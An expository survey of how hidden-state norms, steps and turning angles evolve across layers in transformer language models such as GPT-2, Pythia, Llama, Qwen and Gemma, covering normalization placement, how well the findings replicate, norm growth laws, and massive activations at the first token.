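# Which patterns in residual-stream trajectories hold across language models, sizes and training

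## Residual-stream trajectories and how they are measured

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers with the same structure. At each position in the text, the network holds a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is a hidden state, and the hidden states of one token, in layer order, form a trajectory through the vector space.

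A residual-stream trajectory has a length, and at every layer a speed and a direction. Several research groups have measured these quantities and report, for example, that the vectors grow longer with depth and that the middle layers turn them only a little. Whether such regularities hold for transformers in general, or only for the models studied, depends on which models the groups compared and how each group defined a step or a turn.

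### From a token to a hidden state

The model stores one vector, the embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Looking up this vector gives the starting state h_0. Each layer then applies two sublayers. Attention collects information from the token's own position and from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward sublayer, often called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, write out the arrangement that most text-generating models share. Attention produces a vector a_l, the feed-forward sublayer reads the stream with a_l already in it and produces m_l, and the layer as a whole gives

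h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

The update of layer l is the difference between the two states, u_l = h_l − h_(l-1), which here equals a_l + m_l. After all L layers the final state is the embedding plus every update:

h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_L

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions the hypothesis that some components do this. A trajectory follows a single position, but it also depends on the preceding text, because attention brings in information from other positions at every layer.

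Some models, including GPT-J and Pythia, run the two sublayers in parallel, whereas Llama runs them in sequence (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*). In a parallel layer, both sublayers read h_(l-1), so m_l does not depend on a_l. The layer's update is still a_l + m_l, so a measurement made once per layer means the same thing in both layouts. A measurement made after each sublayer works only in the sequential layout, because a parallel layer has no state between the two sublayers.

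### What normalization does

Transformers contain normalization steps because a sum of dozens of vectors can become very long, and sublayers work better on inputs of a predictable size. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, takes a vector with d entries, subtracts their mean from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by amounts learned in training. Gupta and colleagues describe the same operation geometrically as removing the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1), rescaling the rest to length √d, and applying the learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a variant that requires less computation, leaves out the subtraction of the mean.

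Both operations discard length. A vector x and the vector 5x come out the same, apart from a tiny constant that guards against division by zero. Much therefore depends on where in the layer the normalization sits. With x for the stream and f for a sublayer, four placements occur:

- post-norm: x becomes Norm(x + f(x))
- pre-norm: x becomes x + f(Norm(x))
- output normalization: x becomes x + Norm(f(x))
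- normalization of both input and output: x becomes x + Norm(f(Norm(x)))

According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), post-norm was the original design, and pre-norm is now standard because post-norm makes training unstable. Post-norm rescales the stream itself after every sublayer, so the stream's length can vary only a little. Pre-norm gives each sublayer a normalized copy and leaves the stream itself unscaled. *SiameseNorm* (2026) notes that a sublayer's inputs therefore stay at a fixed scale while the vector it has to change keeps getting larger. When a design normalizes the sublayer's output, the update has length √d before the learned scale is applied (64 in a model of width 4,096), regardless of what the sublayer computed, so only the learned scale determines the size of the layer's step. Pre-norm models normalize the stream once more after the last layer, before computing the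 output scores.

Names for these designs vary between papers, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) calls the fourth design "sandwich" normalization and notes that other writers call it "peri-layernorm". *SiameseNorm* counts the same design as a kind of pre-norm.

Normalization also rotates the copy of the hidden state that a sublayer reads. Gupta and colleagues ran one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between each hidden state and its normalized copy. The average angle at the first normalization in a layer ranged from 11 degrees in Pythia-6.9B to 49 degrees in GPT-Neo 1.3B. Subtracting the mean can explain little of this rotation, because the hidden states in every model except GPT-2 XL were already almost exactly perpendicular to the vector (1, 1, …, 1). The learned scale and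 shift must therefore cause most of it. Because each layer has its own learned scale, a ten-degree rotation in the stream need not produce a ten-degree rotation in the next sublayer's input.

### Steps and turns

Write ‖h‖ for the norm of a vector, its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Three quantities then describe what layer l does to a token:

- raw step: ‖u_l‖
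- relative step: r_l = ‖u_l‖ / ‖h_(l-1)‖
- turning angle: θ_l = arccos( h_(l-1) · h_l / (‖h_(l-1)‖ ‖h_l‖) )

For example, a token's state might have norm 10 at one layer and receive an orthogonal update of norm 3. The relative step is then 0.30, the new norm is √109, or about 10.4, and the state turns by about 17 degrees. At a later layer, the same token's state might have norm 80 and receive an orthogonal update of norm 12, which gives a relative step of 0.15 and a turn of about 8.5 degrees. The raw step is four times as large but the turn is half as large, so correct measurements of the same trajectory can show it speeding up with depth if they use raw steps, or slowing down if they use angles.

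The relative step and the turning angle agree in this example only because the updates are orthogonal. In general, if φ is the angle between the update and the state it joins,

tan θ_l = r_l sin φ / (1 + r_l cos φ)

An update that points in the same direction as the state (φ = 0) lengthens the state without turning it, however large the update is. An update that points in the opposite direction and is shorter than the state shrinks it, also without turning it. For a relative step r below 1, the largest possible turn is arcsin r, so a step of 0.30 can turn the state by at most about 17.5 degrees. The turn is therefore always small when the relative step is small, but it can also be small when the step is large.

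In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) prefer angles. They argue that normalization is so common in language models that the change of direction captures the essential dynamics. The argument has merit, because multiplying a pre-norm model's embeddings and everything its sublayers write by 5 makes each hidden state five times longer but leaves the normalized copies, and so the model's predictions, unchanged. Relative steps and turning angles do not change either. Raw norms and raw steps are in this sense partly a matter of units. Length still matters because it determines how far a later update of a given size can turn the state.

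Residual-stream norms differ a lot between models. Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B have the same width, 4,096, yet Gupta and colleagues found an average norm of 12 in Llama-3-8B and 216 in Pythia-6.9B. A step of length 12 would therefore be as large as the average norm in Llama-3-8B, but only about 6% of it in Pythia-6.9B. Kumar and colleagues compared layers at matched relative depth on arithmetic prompts and found norms in GPT-J and Pythia between 4.8 and 20.1 times those in Llama 3.1 8B.

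Many publications report cosine similarity, cos θ_l, instead of the angle. It holds the same information on a compressed scale. For small turns, 1 − cos θ is close to θ²/2 (with θ in radians), so halving the angle cuts 1 − cos θ to about a quarter. In the example above, 1 − cos θ falls from 0.042 to 0.011 as the angle falls from 17 degrees to 8.5. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) instead plots the relative step and, separately, the cosine between each layer's contribution and the stream it joins, for Llama 3.1 70B. Together these two quantities determine both the turn and the change in norm.

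None of these measures shows whether the path itself bends. The turning angle compares two positions as seen from the origin. A token that starts at (10, 0) and receives the update (0, 3) twice travels in a perfectly straight line, and its turning angles are still about 17 and 14 degrees. To detect a bend one has to compare successive updates. Liu and colleagues record the angle between u_l and u_(l+1) for this purpose, and also the angle between each state and the final one. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, uses the same angle between updates and then replaces ordinary length with one that the output layer defines. If U is the matrix that converts a hidden state into scores for the next token, the length of a step u in this metric is ‖U u‖, roughly the amount by which the step would move the scores if no final normalization intervened. Manson calls this step length salience. His curvature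 formula, with v and a as estimates of velocity and acceleration from three neighboring states, is

κ = √( ‖v‖² ‖a‖² − (v · a)² ) / ‖v‖³

where lengths and products again use the output-based metric. Curvature has the unit of one over length. If every state in a model were five times longer, κ would be a fifth as large, and for that reason its values do not compare across models in the way that angles do.

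### From recorded states to an average

Liu and colleagues used a typical procedure. They ran 4,800 web documents from the FineWeb dataset, each cut to at most 1,024 tokens, through a fully trained model and stored the embedding output and the state after each layer. For about two million token positions, they computed the norm of every state, the angle between neighboring states and the angle between neighboring updates, and averaged the results over tokens. They did this for several sizes of Pythia and for models from the Qwen2.5 and OPT families.

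Other groups choose their positions differently. Kumar and colleagues read only the final token of a prompt, the equals sign of a sum or product. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, average the hidden states over each of 10,000 passages before comparing layers, which removes differences between tokens that Liu and colleagues keep. Averages also depend on whether they include the first token, whose norm is exceptional in many models. The last recorded state may come from before or after the final normalization, which changes the apparent size of the last step.

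Centring is a less visible choice that can greatly change the measured angle. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracts each layer's average state from every vector before computing cosine similarities. Suppose a token's states at two neighboring layers are (100, 3) and (100, −3), and the average over all tokens is (100, 0) at both layers. The turning angle is about 3.4 degrees, but after centring the two vectors point in opposite directions. The turning angle defined above uses the uncentred vectors, which are what the next layer receives. The centred angle instead describes how a token moves relative to other tokens.

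### The model families

Most of the evidence comes from seven model families with downloadable weights. A family is a set of models of different sizes that share an architecture and a training recipe.

| Family | Normalization | Placement | Sublayers | Public training checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | LayerNorm | pre-norm | sequential | none known |
| OPT (Meta) | LayerNorm | pre-norm, except the 350M model | sequential | unclear |
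| Pythia (EleutherAI) | LayerNorm | pre-norm | parallel | yes |
| Llama (Meta) | RMSNorm | pre-norm | sequential | none known |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 (Alibaba) | RMSNorm | pre-norm | sequential | none known |
| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | RMSNorm | output normalization | sequential | yes |
| Gemma (Google) | RMSNorm | pre-norm in the first version, input and output in Gemma 2 and 3 | sequential | none known |

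Published classifications of OLMo 2's normalization contradict each other. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which examines the normalization weights of 16 models, lists OLMo 2 as post-norm. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) groups it with Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as models that normalize both the input and the output of a sublayer. In OLMo 2's public code, each sublayer takes the unnormalized stream as input, and the model normalizes the sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. The stream itself stays unnormalized, so OLMo 2 is not post-norm in the original sense, and its trajectory can grow.

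Researchers need checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, to tell when a pattern appears. The evidence on timing is limited to Pythia and OLMo 2. Gahtan and colleagues use the intermediate checkpoints of both, and those for OLMo 2 extend to five trillion tokens of training text.

### Grades of replication

A pattern that several publications report may still rest on very similar models. The following grades separate the cases.

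1. One model. The pattern could come from anything about that model, including chance in its training run.
2. Several sizes of one family. This shows that the pattern does not need a particular width or number of layers.
3. Several families of similar design, such as Llama and Qwen2.5, which are both sequential pre-norm models with RMSNorm but come from different companies with different training data and tokenizers.
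4. Families with different normalization, such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Only this comparison can show that a pattern does not depend on pre-norm.
5. Several random seeds, meaning training runs that repeat the same architecture and data from a different random start. They test for chance, and they can accompany any of the other grades.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data. This definition helps identify what each comparison varies. Two seeds differ in initial weights and often in data order, as in the pair of 7-billion-parameter runs trained on one dataset for *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Two sizes of Pythia differ in architectural dimensions and therefore in initial weights, but they share the data, tokenizer, placement of normalization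 and parallel layout. If any of these shared features causes a pattern, every size will show it, and testing a sixth size after five adds almost no evidence that other families will show it too.

On a measure used by Gahtan and colleagues, a model's family predicts the result better than its size does. They summarize in a single number how similar the hidden states of different layers are, and record how far each model falls below the value that mutually unrelated updates would produce. The shortfall is 23 to 28% across five sizes of Pythia and 40 to 41% across three sizes of OLMo 2, although the OLMo 2 models range from 1 to 13 billion parameters. It varies more within Qwen3.5, from 32 to 44%. The five Pythia models are therefore closer to one observation than to five. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compare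 67 models on a different quantity, the amount of attention that each token of a text receives. The correlation between each model and the consensus of the others averages 0.87, but agreement is highest between a model and a version trained from it and lowest between unrelated models.

One part of a finding can replicate across seeds while another fails. Trott followed attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token through 16 checkpoints of Pythia, using nine seeds at each of four sizes. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, in nearly every run, but the layer that held them varied. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that heads that help resolve ambiguous words also emerged at a consistent time but in different layers across seeds of Pythia-14M. Neither study measured trajectories, but a claim such as "the turn is smallest in layer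 9" also describes both a shape and a location, and the location may be less likely to replicate across seeds.

It is hard to isolate the cause of a difference between model families. Pythia and OLMo 2, for example, differ in the placement and type of normalization, the sublayer layout, the data and the length of training. If both show a pattern, none of these differences matters much to it. If only one does, finding out which difference is responsible would require a pair of models trained to differ in a single respect.

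## Growth of the norm with depth

In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm of the residual stream grows almost exponentially from layer 5 to layer 41, by about 4.5% per layer and 4.9-fold overall. Interpretability researchers reported this in 2023 after averaging the norm at each layer over dozens of prompts. They left out the first position in each prompt, where the norm behaves differently.

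The software used for these measurements rewrites the weights so that every hidden state has a mean of zero. Gupta and colleagues report an average angle of 101.5 degrees between GPT2-XL's hidden states and the vector (1, 1, …, 1). At that angle, removing the mean shortens a hidden state by only about 2%, so the rewriting can have had little effect on the measured growth.

The 2023 work also covered other GPT-2 models and models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In most of them, the norm grew roughly exponentially over long stretches of layers. In GPT-2 small and its distilled version, it grew faster than exponentially, meaning the growth factor per layer rose with depth. In some of the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the norm fell at the very end.

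### Two growth laws

A sum of many vectors usually gets longer as more vectors join it, so growth alone is not surprising. How fast it should grow depends on the lengths and directions of the updates. If r is the relative step and φ the angle between the update and the state it joins, then

‖h_l‖² = ‖h_(l-1)‖² (1 + 2 r cos φ + r²)

Suppose first that every update is orthogonal to the state, so that cos φ = 0. If every update also has the same length s, the squared norm rises by s² at each layer, and

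‖h_l‖ = √( ‖h_0‖² + l s² )

The norm then grows roughly as the square root of depth. If instead the relative step r is the same at every layer, the norm grows exponentially:

‖h_l‖ = ‖h_0‖ (1 + r²)^(l/2)

For the norm to grow by a factor of 1.045 per layer, √(1 + r²) must equal 1.045, which gives r ≈ 0.30. Each update would then have to be almost a third as long as the state it is added to.

The table compares the two laws in a 48-layer model. In the square-root case the embedding has the length of one update.

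| Quantity | Equal raw steps | Equal relative steps (r ≈ 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over all 48 layers | 7.0 times | 8.3 times |
| Growth from layer 5 to layer 41 | 2.6 times | 4.9 times |
| Factor at layer 6 | 1.080 | 1.045 |
| Factor at layer 41 | 1.012 | 1.045 |
| Length of the last update, relative to the first | 1 | 7.9 |
| Turning angle at the last layer | 8 degrees | 17 degrees |

The totals of 7.0 and 8.3 are too close to distinguish the laws by measuring only at the two ends of the network, especially since the size of the embedding can vary. Between the ends, growth under the square-root law is quick in the first layers and then slows, while growth under the exponential law continues at the same rate. The straight stretch of GPT2-XL's curve is therefore the main evidence that its growth is exponential.

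The updates in GPT2-XL must point partly along the existing state, because adding the sublayer outputs as though they were uncorrelated with it produces far less growth than the model shows. The relative step of 0.30, which assumes orthogonal updates, is therefore too high. A relative step of 0.15 gives the same 4.5% growth if the update makes an angle of about 77 degrees with the state, and the layer then turns the state by 8 degrees, compared with 17 for the orthogonal update. If the update is perfectly aligned with the state, a relative step of 0.045 is enough and the state does not turn. A growth factor g thus sets a lower limit of g − 1 on the relative step but does not determine the turning angle.

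Exponential growth in the norm can look flat through the middle layers. If the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, the first 24 of 48 layers produce only about a quarter of the total increase. So a paper can describe each middle layer as changing the norm only slightly, and the growth can still be exponential. But 16 layers at this rate double the norm, so if the norm is about the same at both ends of a 16-layer stretch, it did not grow at this rate there.

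### Where the growth comes from

Gupta and colleagues attribute the growing norm to accumulation, since each layer adds two more vectors to the stream. This explains why the norm grows, but in a pre-norm model it does not by itself explain why the growth is exponential. The sublayers read a copy of the stream rescaled to a fixed length, so they do not automatically write longer vectors when the stream gets longer. If all layers had similar weights and wrote in unrelated directions, the norm would grow with the square root of depth. For the growth to be exponential, later layers have to write longer vectors or align them more closely with the stream.

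In GPT2-XL, the outputs of both sublayers grow longer with depth, although attention's contribution falls behind after about layer 30. The 2023 analysis examined whether the weights explained this growth. For attention, it used the product of the two matrices that determine what a head copies from other positions and how it writes the result. The Frobenius norm of this product, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the typical length of its output for a random input. It grew with depth at about the same rate as the actual attention outputs.

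The researchers gave the feed-forward sublayers random input vectors of the same normalized length at every layer. The outputs still grew longer from layer 30 to layer 43, at the rate seen in normal operation. None of the feed-forward weight matrices grew at that rate when measured separately. But the share of neurons with a positive input rose from about layer 5 to layer 20, and more active neurons produce a longer output.

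These tests show that at least part of the growth comes from what the layers have learned, but they do not reproduce the actual lengths. Random inputs activate about four times as many feed-forward neurons as real hidden states do, and the summed output of the attention heads is about five times as long for a random input as the real attention output. Real hidden states evidently have structure that random vectors lack, and the tests do not establish how much of the growth depends on that structure.

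### Overshadowing and cancelling

The explanation offered in 2023 is that the norm grows because it is difficult to delete something from the stream. To remove a vector v, a sublayer must write exactly −v. But its normalized input contains v divided by the length of the whole state, without the length itself. The sublayer would have to estimate that length from the direction of its input or use a typical value. Adding new information doesn't require knowing the length. If each layer writes slightly longer vectors than the one before, old content shrinks as a share of the total without any layer having to cancel it.

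Norms vary enough between tokens that treating them as fixed would cause substantial errors. Gupta and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the norm was 16% of its mean in GPT2-XL and 26% in Llama-3-8B. After normalization and the learned scale, it was about 2% in both. A sublayer that wrote −v to cancel v in a state of average norm would be off by roughly 16% or 26% of v for a typical token, though a few positions with extreme norms inflate these figures.

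Exponential growth is equivalent to gradual forgetting, and for a pre-norm model the equivalence is exact apart from the small constant in the normalization formula. Let g be the growth factor and define a rescaled state h′_l = h_l / g^l. Then

h′_l = h′_(l-1) / g + u_l / g^l

The rescaled states have a constant norm, and every sublayer still receives the same input because normalization discards length. A model with g = 1.045 therefore computes the same function as a model whose stream does not grow but whose old content shrinks by 4.3% at each layer. Content that is written once and never reinforced loses half its relative size in about 16 layers. Under the square-root law, old content fades more slowly as depth increases, because its share halves only when the depth quadruples.

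The equivalence shows what growth does but not why training produces it. One objection is that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training recipes include, should discourage weights from growing exponentially with depth. The OPT and GPT-Neo models had a weight decay of 0.1, and Pythia had one of 0.01. The objection is weaker if the growth is in the learned scales of the normalization steps, which recipes often exempt from the penalty. The measurement of the attention weights in GPT2-XL multiplied those scales into the matrices, so it cannot distinguish growth in the scales from growth in the matrices themselves.

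The norm falls at the end of some Pythia and GPT-Neo models, which is another difficulty for the overshadowing account. By the formula above, an update shortens the state only if cos φ is below −r/2. With a relative step of 0.5, the update must point more than 104.5 degrees away from the state. These layers therefore cancel part of the stream, which the account treats as hard, perhaps because they can predict the state's length well enough. Another suggestion is that the last layers adapt to how a particular model turns hidden states into token scores. This fits the fact that the declines occurred in the last two layers, but that work did not test it. The overshadowing account is still a plausible conjecture about the middle of the network, but no experiment has manipulated the growth and observed what happens to old content.

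### Growth by model family

Later measurements extend to Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) ran 128-token passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. Kumar and colleagues measured GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B at five layers each.

| Model | Normalization | Layers covered | Total growth | Average factor per layer |
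|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | pre-norm | 5 to 41 of 48 | 4.9 | 1.045 |
| GPT-2 small | pre-norm | not given by number | 4.3 | unknown |
| GPT-J 6B | pre-norm | 4 to 24 of 28 | 3.1 | 1.058 |
| Pythia 6.9B | pre-norm | 4 to 28 of 32 | 3.7 | 1.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pre-norm | 4 to 28 of 32 | 8.8 | 1.095 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | pre-norm | not given by number | 4.4 | unknown |
| Gemma-2-2B | input and output | not given by number | 1.5 | unknown |

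The total for GPT2-XL is calculated from its rate, and the average factors for GPT-J, Pythia and Llama are calculated from their totals. An average factor is the constant rate that would have produced the same total, so it does not imply that growth was exponential.

All seven norms increase, and Gupta and colleagues found the same in their seven models, which add GPT-Neo 1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to the list. They describe the growth as most extreme in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, whereas in the table Llama 3.1 8B has by far the largest growth factor of the three models that Kumar and colleagues compare. The two findings are compatible because a norm that starts larger can increase by more in absolute terms and still have a smaller growth factor. Pythia's norm is at least 4.8 times Llama's at matched layers, so if Llama's rises from 1 to 8.8, Pythia's must end at 42 or more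 and, with a growth factor of 3.7, start at 11 or more. Pythia's norm then increases by about four times as much as Llama's, although its growth factor is less than half as large.

The measurements by Kumar and colleagues begin at layer 4, which makes them more informative about the form of the growth than a comparison of a network's two ends would be. Under the square-root law, the squared norm can rise at most sevenfold between layers 4 and 28, so the norm can rise at most 2.6-fold. For GPT-J, measured between layers 4 and 24, the limit is 2.4-fold. Growth exceeds these limits in all three models, so orthogonal updates of equal length cannot explain it.

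That result does not establish exponential growth. If all updates had the same length and pointed along the stream, the norm would grow linearly with depth, by a factor of up to 6 in GPT-J and 7 in the other two models. Growth in GPT-J and Pythia falls between the square-root and linear limits, so updates of equal length that partly align with the stream could produce it. Llama's factor of 8.8 exceeds the linear limit, so its norm must gain more per layer across some later layers than it did at the start, because the updates become longer or align more closely with the stream.

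These factors come from a single position in arithmetic prompts, where the model has to produce the answer, and norms at ordinary words could grow at a different rate. Kumar and colleagues also left out the last several layers, reasoning that the states there mostly reflect the answer about to be written, so their totals would miss any decline in those layers.

### A disagreement between totals and rates

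Dhor and Chen report both a growth factor per layer and a total, and the two are hard to reconcile. The factors per layer are 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base. At 1.111 per layer, GPT-2 small would need about 14 layers to reach its total of 4.3, but it has 12. Qwen3-8B-Base would reach its total of 4.4 in just over five of its 36 layers. The layers they name for their analyses lie at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the depth. If the total for Qwen covers only that range, 18 layers at 1.326 would still multiply the norm by about 160 rather than 4.4.

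The mismatch most likely arises because the per-layer factor describes only one layer or a few, while the total covers a longer range over which the growth rate changes. If so, the norm does not grow exponentially over the whole range in either Qwen or GPT-2 small. Differences in averaging could add to the mismatch. The average of many tokens' growth factors is not the same as the growth factor of their average norm, which a few positions can dominate. In a passage of 128 tokens, one position with a norm 30 times the usual value raises the average norm by 23%.

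As further evidence, Dhor and Chen fit a linear map that predicts a set of features of the next hidden state from the same features of the current one. An eigenvalue above 1 means that some combination of features grows by that factor at each layer. After they added the logarithm of the norm to the features, the largest eigenvalues for the three models were 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291. These values are within a few percent of the measured growth factors, which they regard as a prediction that could have failed.

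The agreement is looser for the growth itself. The 13.7% growth per layer for GPT-2 small is about a quarter more than the measured 11.1%, and the 10.7% for Gemma is almost two fifths more than the measured 7.7%. The choice of feature is also a problem. When a norm grows by a constant factor, its logarithm increases by a constant amount, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 together with a constant term. The matching eigenvalue therefore probably reflects other features, such as those linear in the hidden state. The result supports growth at the layers where Dhor and Chen fitted the map, but it is weak evidence that the rate is constant across layers.

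### What the placement of normalization changes

Six of the seven models in the table are pre-norm. Post-norm rescales the stream after every sublayer, so updates cannot accumulate in its norm. OPT-350M is post-norm and should therefore lack the cumulative growth of the smaller and larger OPT models.

With output normalization, all raw steps have about the same length if the learned scales are equal across layers. The norm then grows as the square root of depth when updates are orthogonal, and linearly in the limit where they are aligned. It can grow exponentially only if the learned scales rise exponentially with depth or the updates align more and more closely.

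Gemma-2-2B, which normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer, provides a rough test of the square-root law. Its width is 2,304, so with a learned scale of 1 every sublayer adds a vector of length 48. If the updates were orthogonal and the embedding had the same length, the norm would grow 7.3-fold over the model's 52 sublayers, but only 1.7-fold between one quarter and three quarters of its depth. Dhor and Chen report total growth of 1.5-fold for Gemma, 4.3-fold for GPT-2 small and 4.4-fold for Qwen. If these totals cover that middle half, the square-root law is adequate for Gemma, but the other two models exceed even the threefold increase that straight-line growth would allow.

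This contrast is expected from the placement of normalization, but it depends on an assumption about the range of layers and on a single Gemma model. Gemma's local factor of 1.077 also fits less well, because in the same idealized model the norm should grow by a factor of only about 1.04 per layer in the middle of the network.

The learned scales could also be far from 1. Gemma 2 stores each scale as its difference from 1, so a stored value of zero leaves the normalized output unchanged (noted for Gemma-2-27B by Hollowell, 2026, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*). Hollowell also found that half-precision arithmetic in Gemma-2-27B produced invalid numbers in the residual stream at layer 31 of 46. Half precision cannot represent values above 65,504, and with scales of 1 the norm would have reached only about 4,300 by that layer, even if all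 the updates were perfectly aligned. If an overflow in the stream caused the failure, some scales must be far larger than 1. The overflow could instead have happened inside a sublayer, so the observation does not establish the size of the stream, but it is a reason not to assume that output normalization keeps the norm small.

Scaling the normalized copy down with depth, for example by 1/√l at layer l, can also limit the growth of a pre-norm model's residual stream. If a sublayer's output is proportional to its input, which is only approximately true, the updates have lengths s, s/√2, s/√3 and so on. Over L layers, their squared lengths add up to about s²(ln L + 0.58), so if the updates are orthogonal, the norm grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of depth. In a 48-layer model that starts at length s, this reduces the total growth from 7.0-fold to 2.3-fold.

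The smaller norm does not necessarily give later layers more influence. In this idealized case, the relative step at layer 48 also falls, from 0.14 to about 0.06, because the update shrinks by a larger factor than the stream. Training can change this by giving later layers larger weights, and with exact proportionality it could undo the scaling completely. The effect of such a design on a trained model therefore depends on the learned weights.

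### Which claim replicates

The norm grows from the early layers to the late ones in every model in the table and in all seven models of the 2024 survey. This growth appears with LayerNorm and with RMSNorm, in parallel and in sequential layouts, and in models from several companies. By the grades of replication set out earlier, it has been replicated across several families of similar design. Gemma-2-2B, which places normalization differently, also shows growth, but it is one small model and its norm grows only by a factor of 1.5. No comparison across random seeds supports any of the growth figures. Dhor and Chen analyzed versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in their seed, but they report norm growth only for the other three models.

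The evidence for exponential growth covers fewer models. It is clearest over the long middle stretch of GPT2-XL, and the 2023 plots show similar stretches in most of the other models they cover. GPT-2 small is an exception in those plots, and the figures for Qwen3-8B-Base are inconsistent with a constant growth rate over the middle half of the network. The published totals for GPT-J, Pythia and Llama rule out the simple square-root law but could fit other curves.

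The norm's average growth rate varies between models, from 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL to 9.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. Over 24 layers, the norm grows 2.9-fold at the lower rate and 8.8-fold at the higher one, so using GPT2-XL's rate would underestimate Llama's growth by a factor of three.

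## The first token's separate path

The 2023 measurements of GPT-2 left out the first position because its norm grows much faster than the norm at other positions. In many language models, the first token's hidden state becomes tens or hundreds of times longer than the other tokens' hidden states within a few layers. It then stays almost constant through the middle of the network, and the norms become similar again near the end.

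### A few very large coordinates

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced the long vectors to a few entries. They call an entry of a hidden state a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest entries were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. Massive activations in this model occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break.

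The ratio of the first two values is 1.69 and that of the other two is 1.68, which suggests that each pair belongs to one token. A state with entries of 2,622 and 1,547 has a norm of at least 3,044. If each of its other 4,094 entries had a magnitude of 1, five times the median, they would add less than 1 to that norm. Two coordinates therefore almost entirely determine the state's length and direction.

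*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer and afterwards keep a stable direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early sublayers write the large values, and that a few late sublayers write values of similar size and opposite sign. They number the sublayers separately. Converted to layers, their results are:

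| Model | Layers | Large values appear in | Large values cancel in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

In all six models a feed-forward sublayer writes the large values. This sublayer multiplies two linear functions of its input, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity. In Llama 2 7B, the nonlinearity has almost no effect on the tokens concerned, so each output coordinate is approximately a quadratic function of the normalized input x. For the coordinates that become massive, a single direction s dominates this function:

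output ≈ λ (s · x)² = λ d cos² α

Here λ is a large constant that depends on the coordinate, d is the model's width, and α is the angle between s and x. In a model of width 4,096, d cos² α averages 1 for a random direction and equals 4,096 for an input aligned with s, so only tokens whose x is nearly aligned with s receive a huge update. The massive coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they rise together and in fixed proportions.

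### Why the first token

Attention never reads later positions, so the first token is unaffected by the rest of the text. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, put a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) in front of every text. The first position then has the same trajectory in every document, and the model can learn to send this fixed state along s.

Sun and colleagues (2024) suggest that the first token is a convenient place to store a constant because every later position can read it. They add that periods and line breaks carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B use only the first token for this purpose, whereas Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B also use delimiters and words such as "and" or "of".

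Including BOS can change where massive activations appear. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the first period when the text has no BOS, and at BOS instead when the text starts with it. In Llama-2, they appear at the first position, whichever token is there. Two measurements of Mistral-7B on the same text can therefore disagree about the first position because only one included BOS.

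### The link to attention sinks

Each head in an attention sublayer assigns weights to the positions it can attend to and outputs the weighted sum of their value vectors. The weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot give every position zero weight, but it can put most of its weight on a token that contributes almost nothing to the sum. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and in most models it is the first token.

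Normalization makes a massive state easy for heads to detect. In the LLaMA2-7B example, RMSNorm reduces the state's norm from 3,044 to 64 before the learned scale applies. The two large entries become about 55 and 33, and an entry of median size becomes 0.004. Later layers therefore receive nearly the same vector from this token whatever the text, with two entries dominating it, so their heads can learn to attend to it by default.

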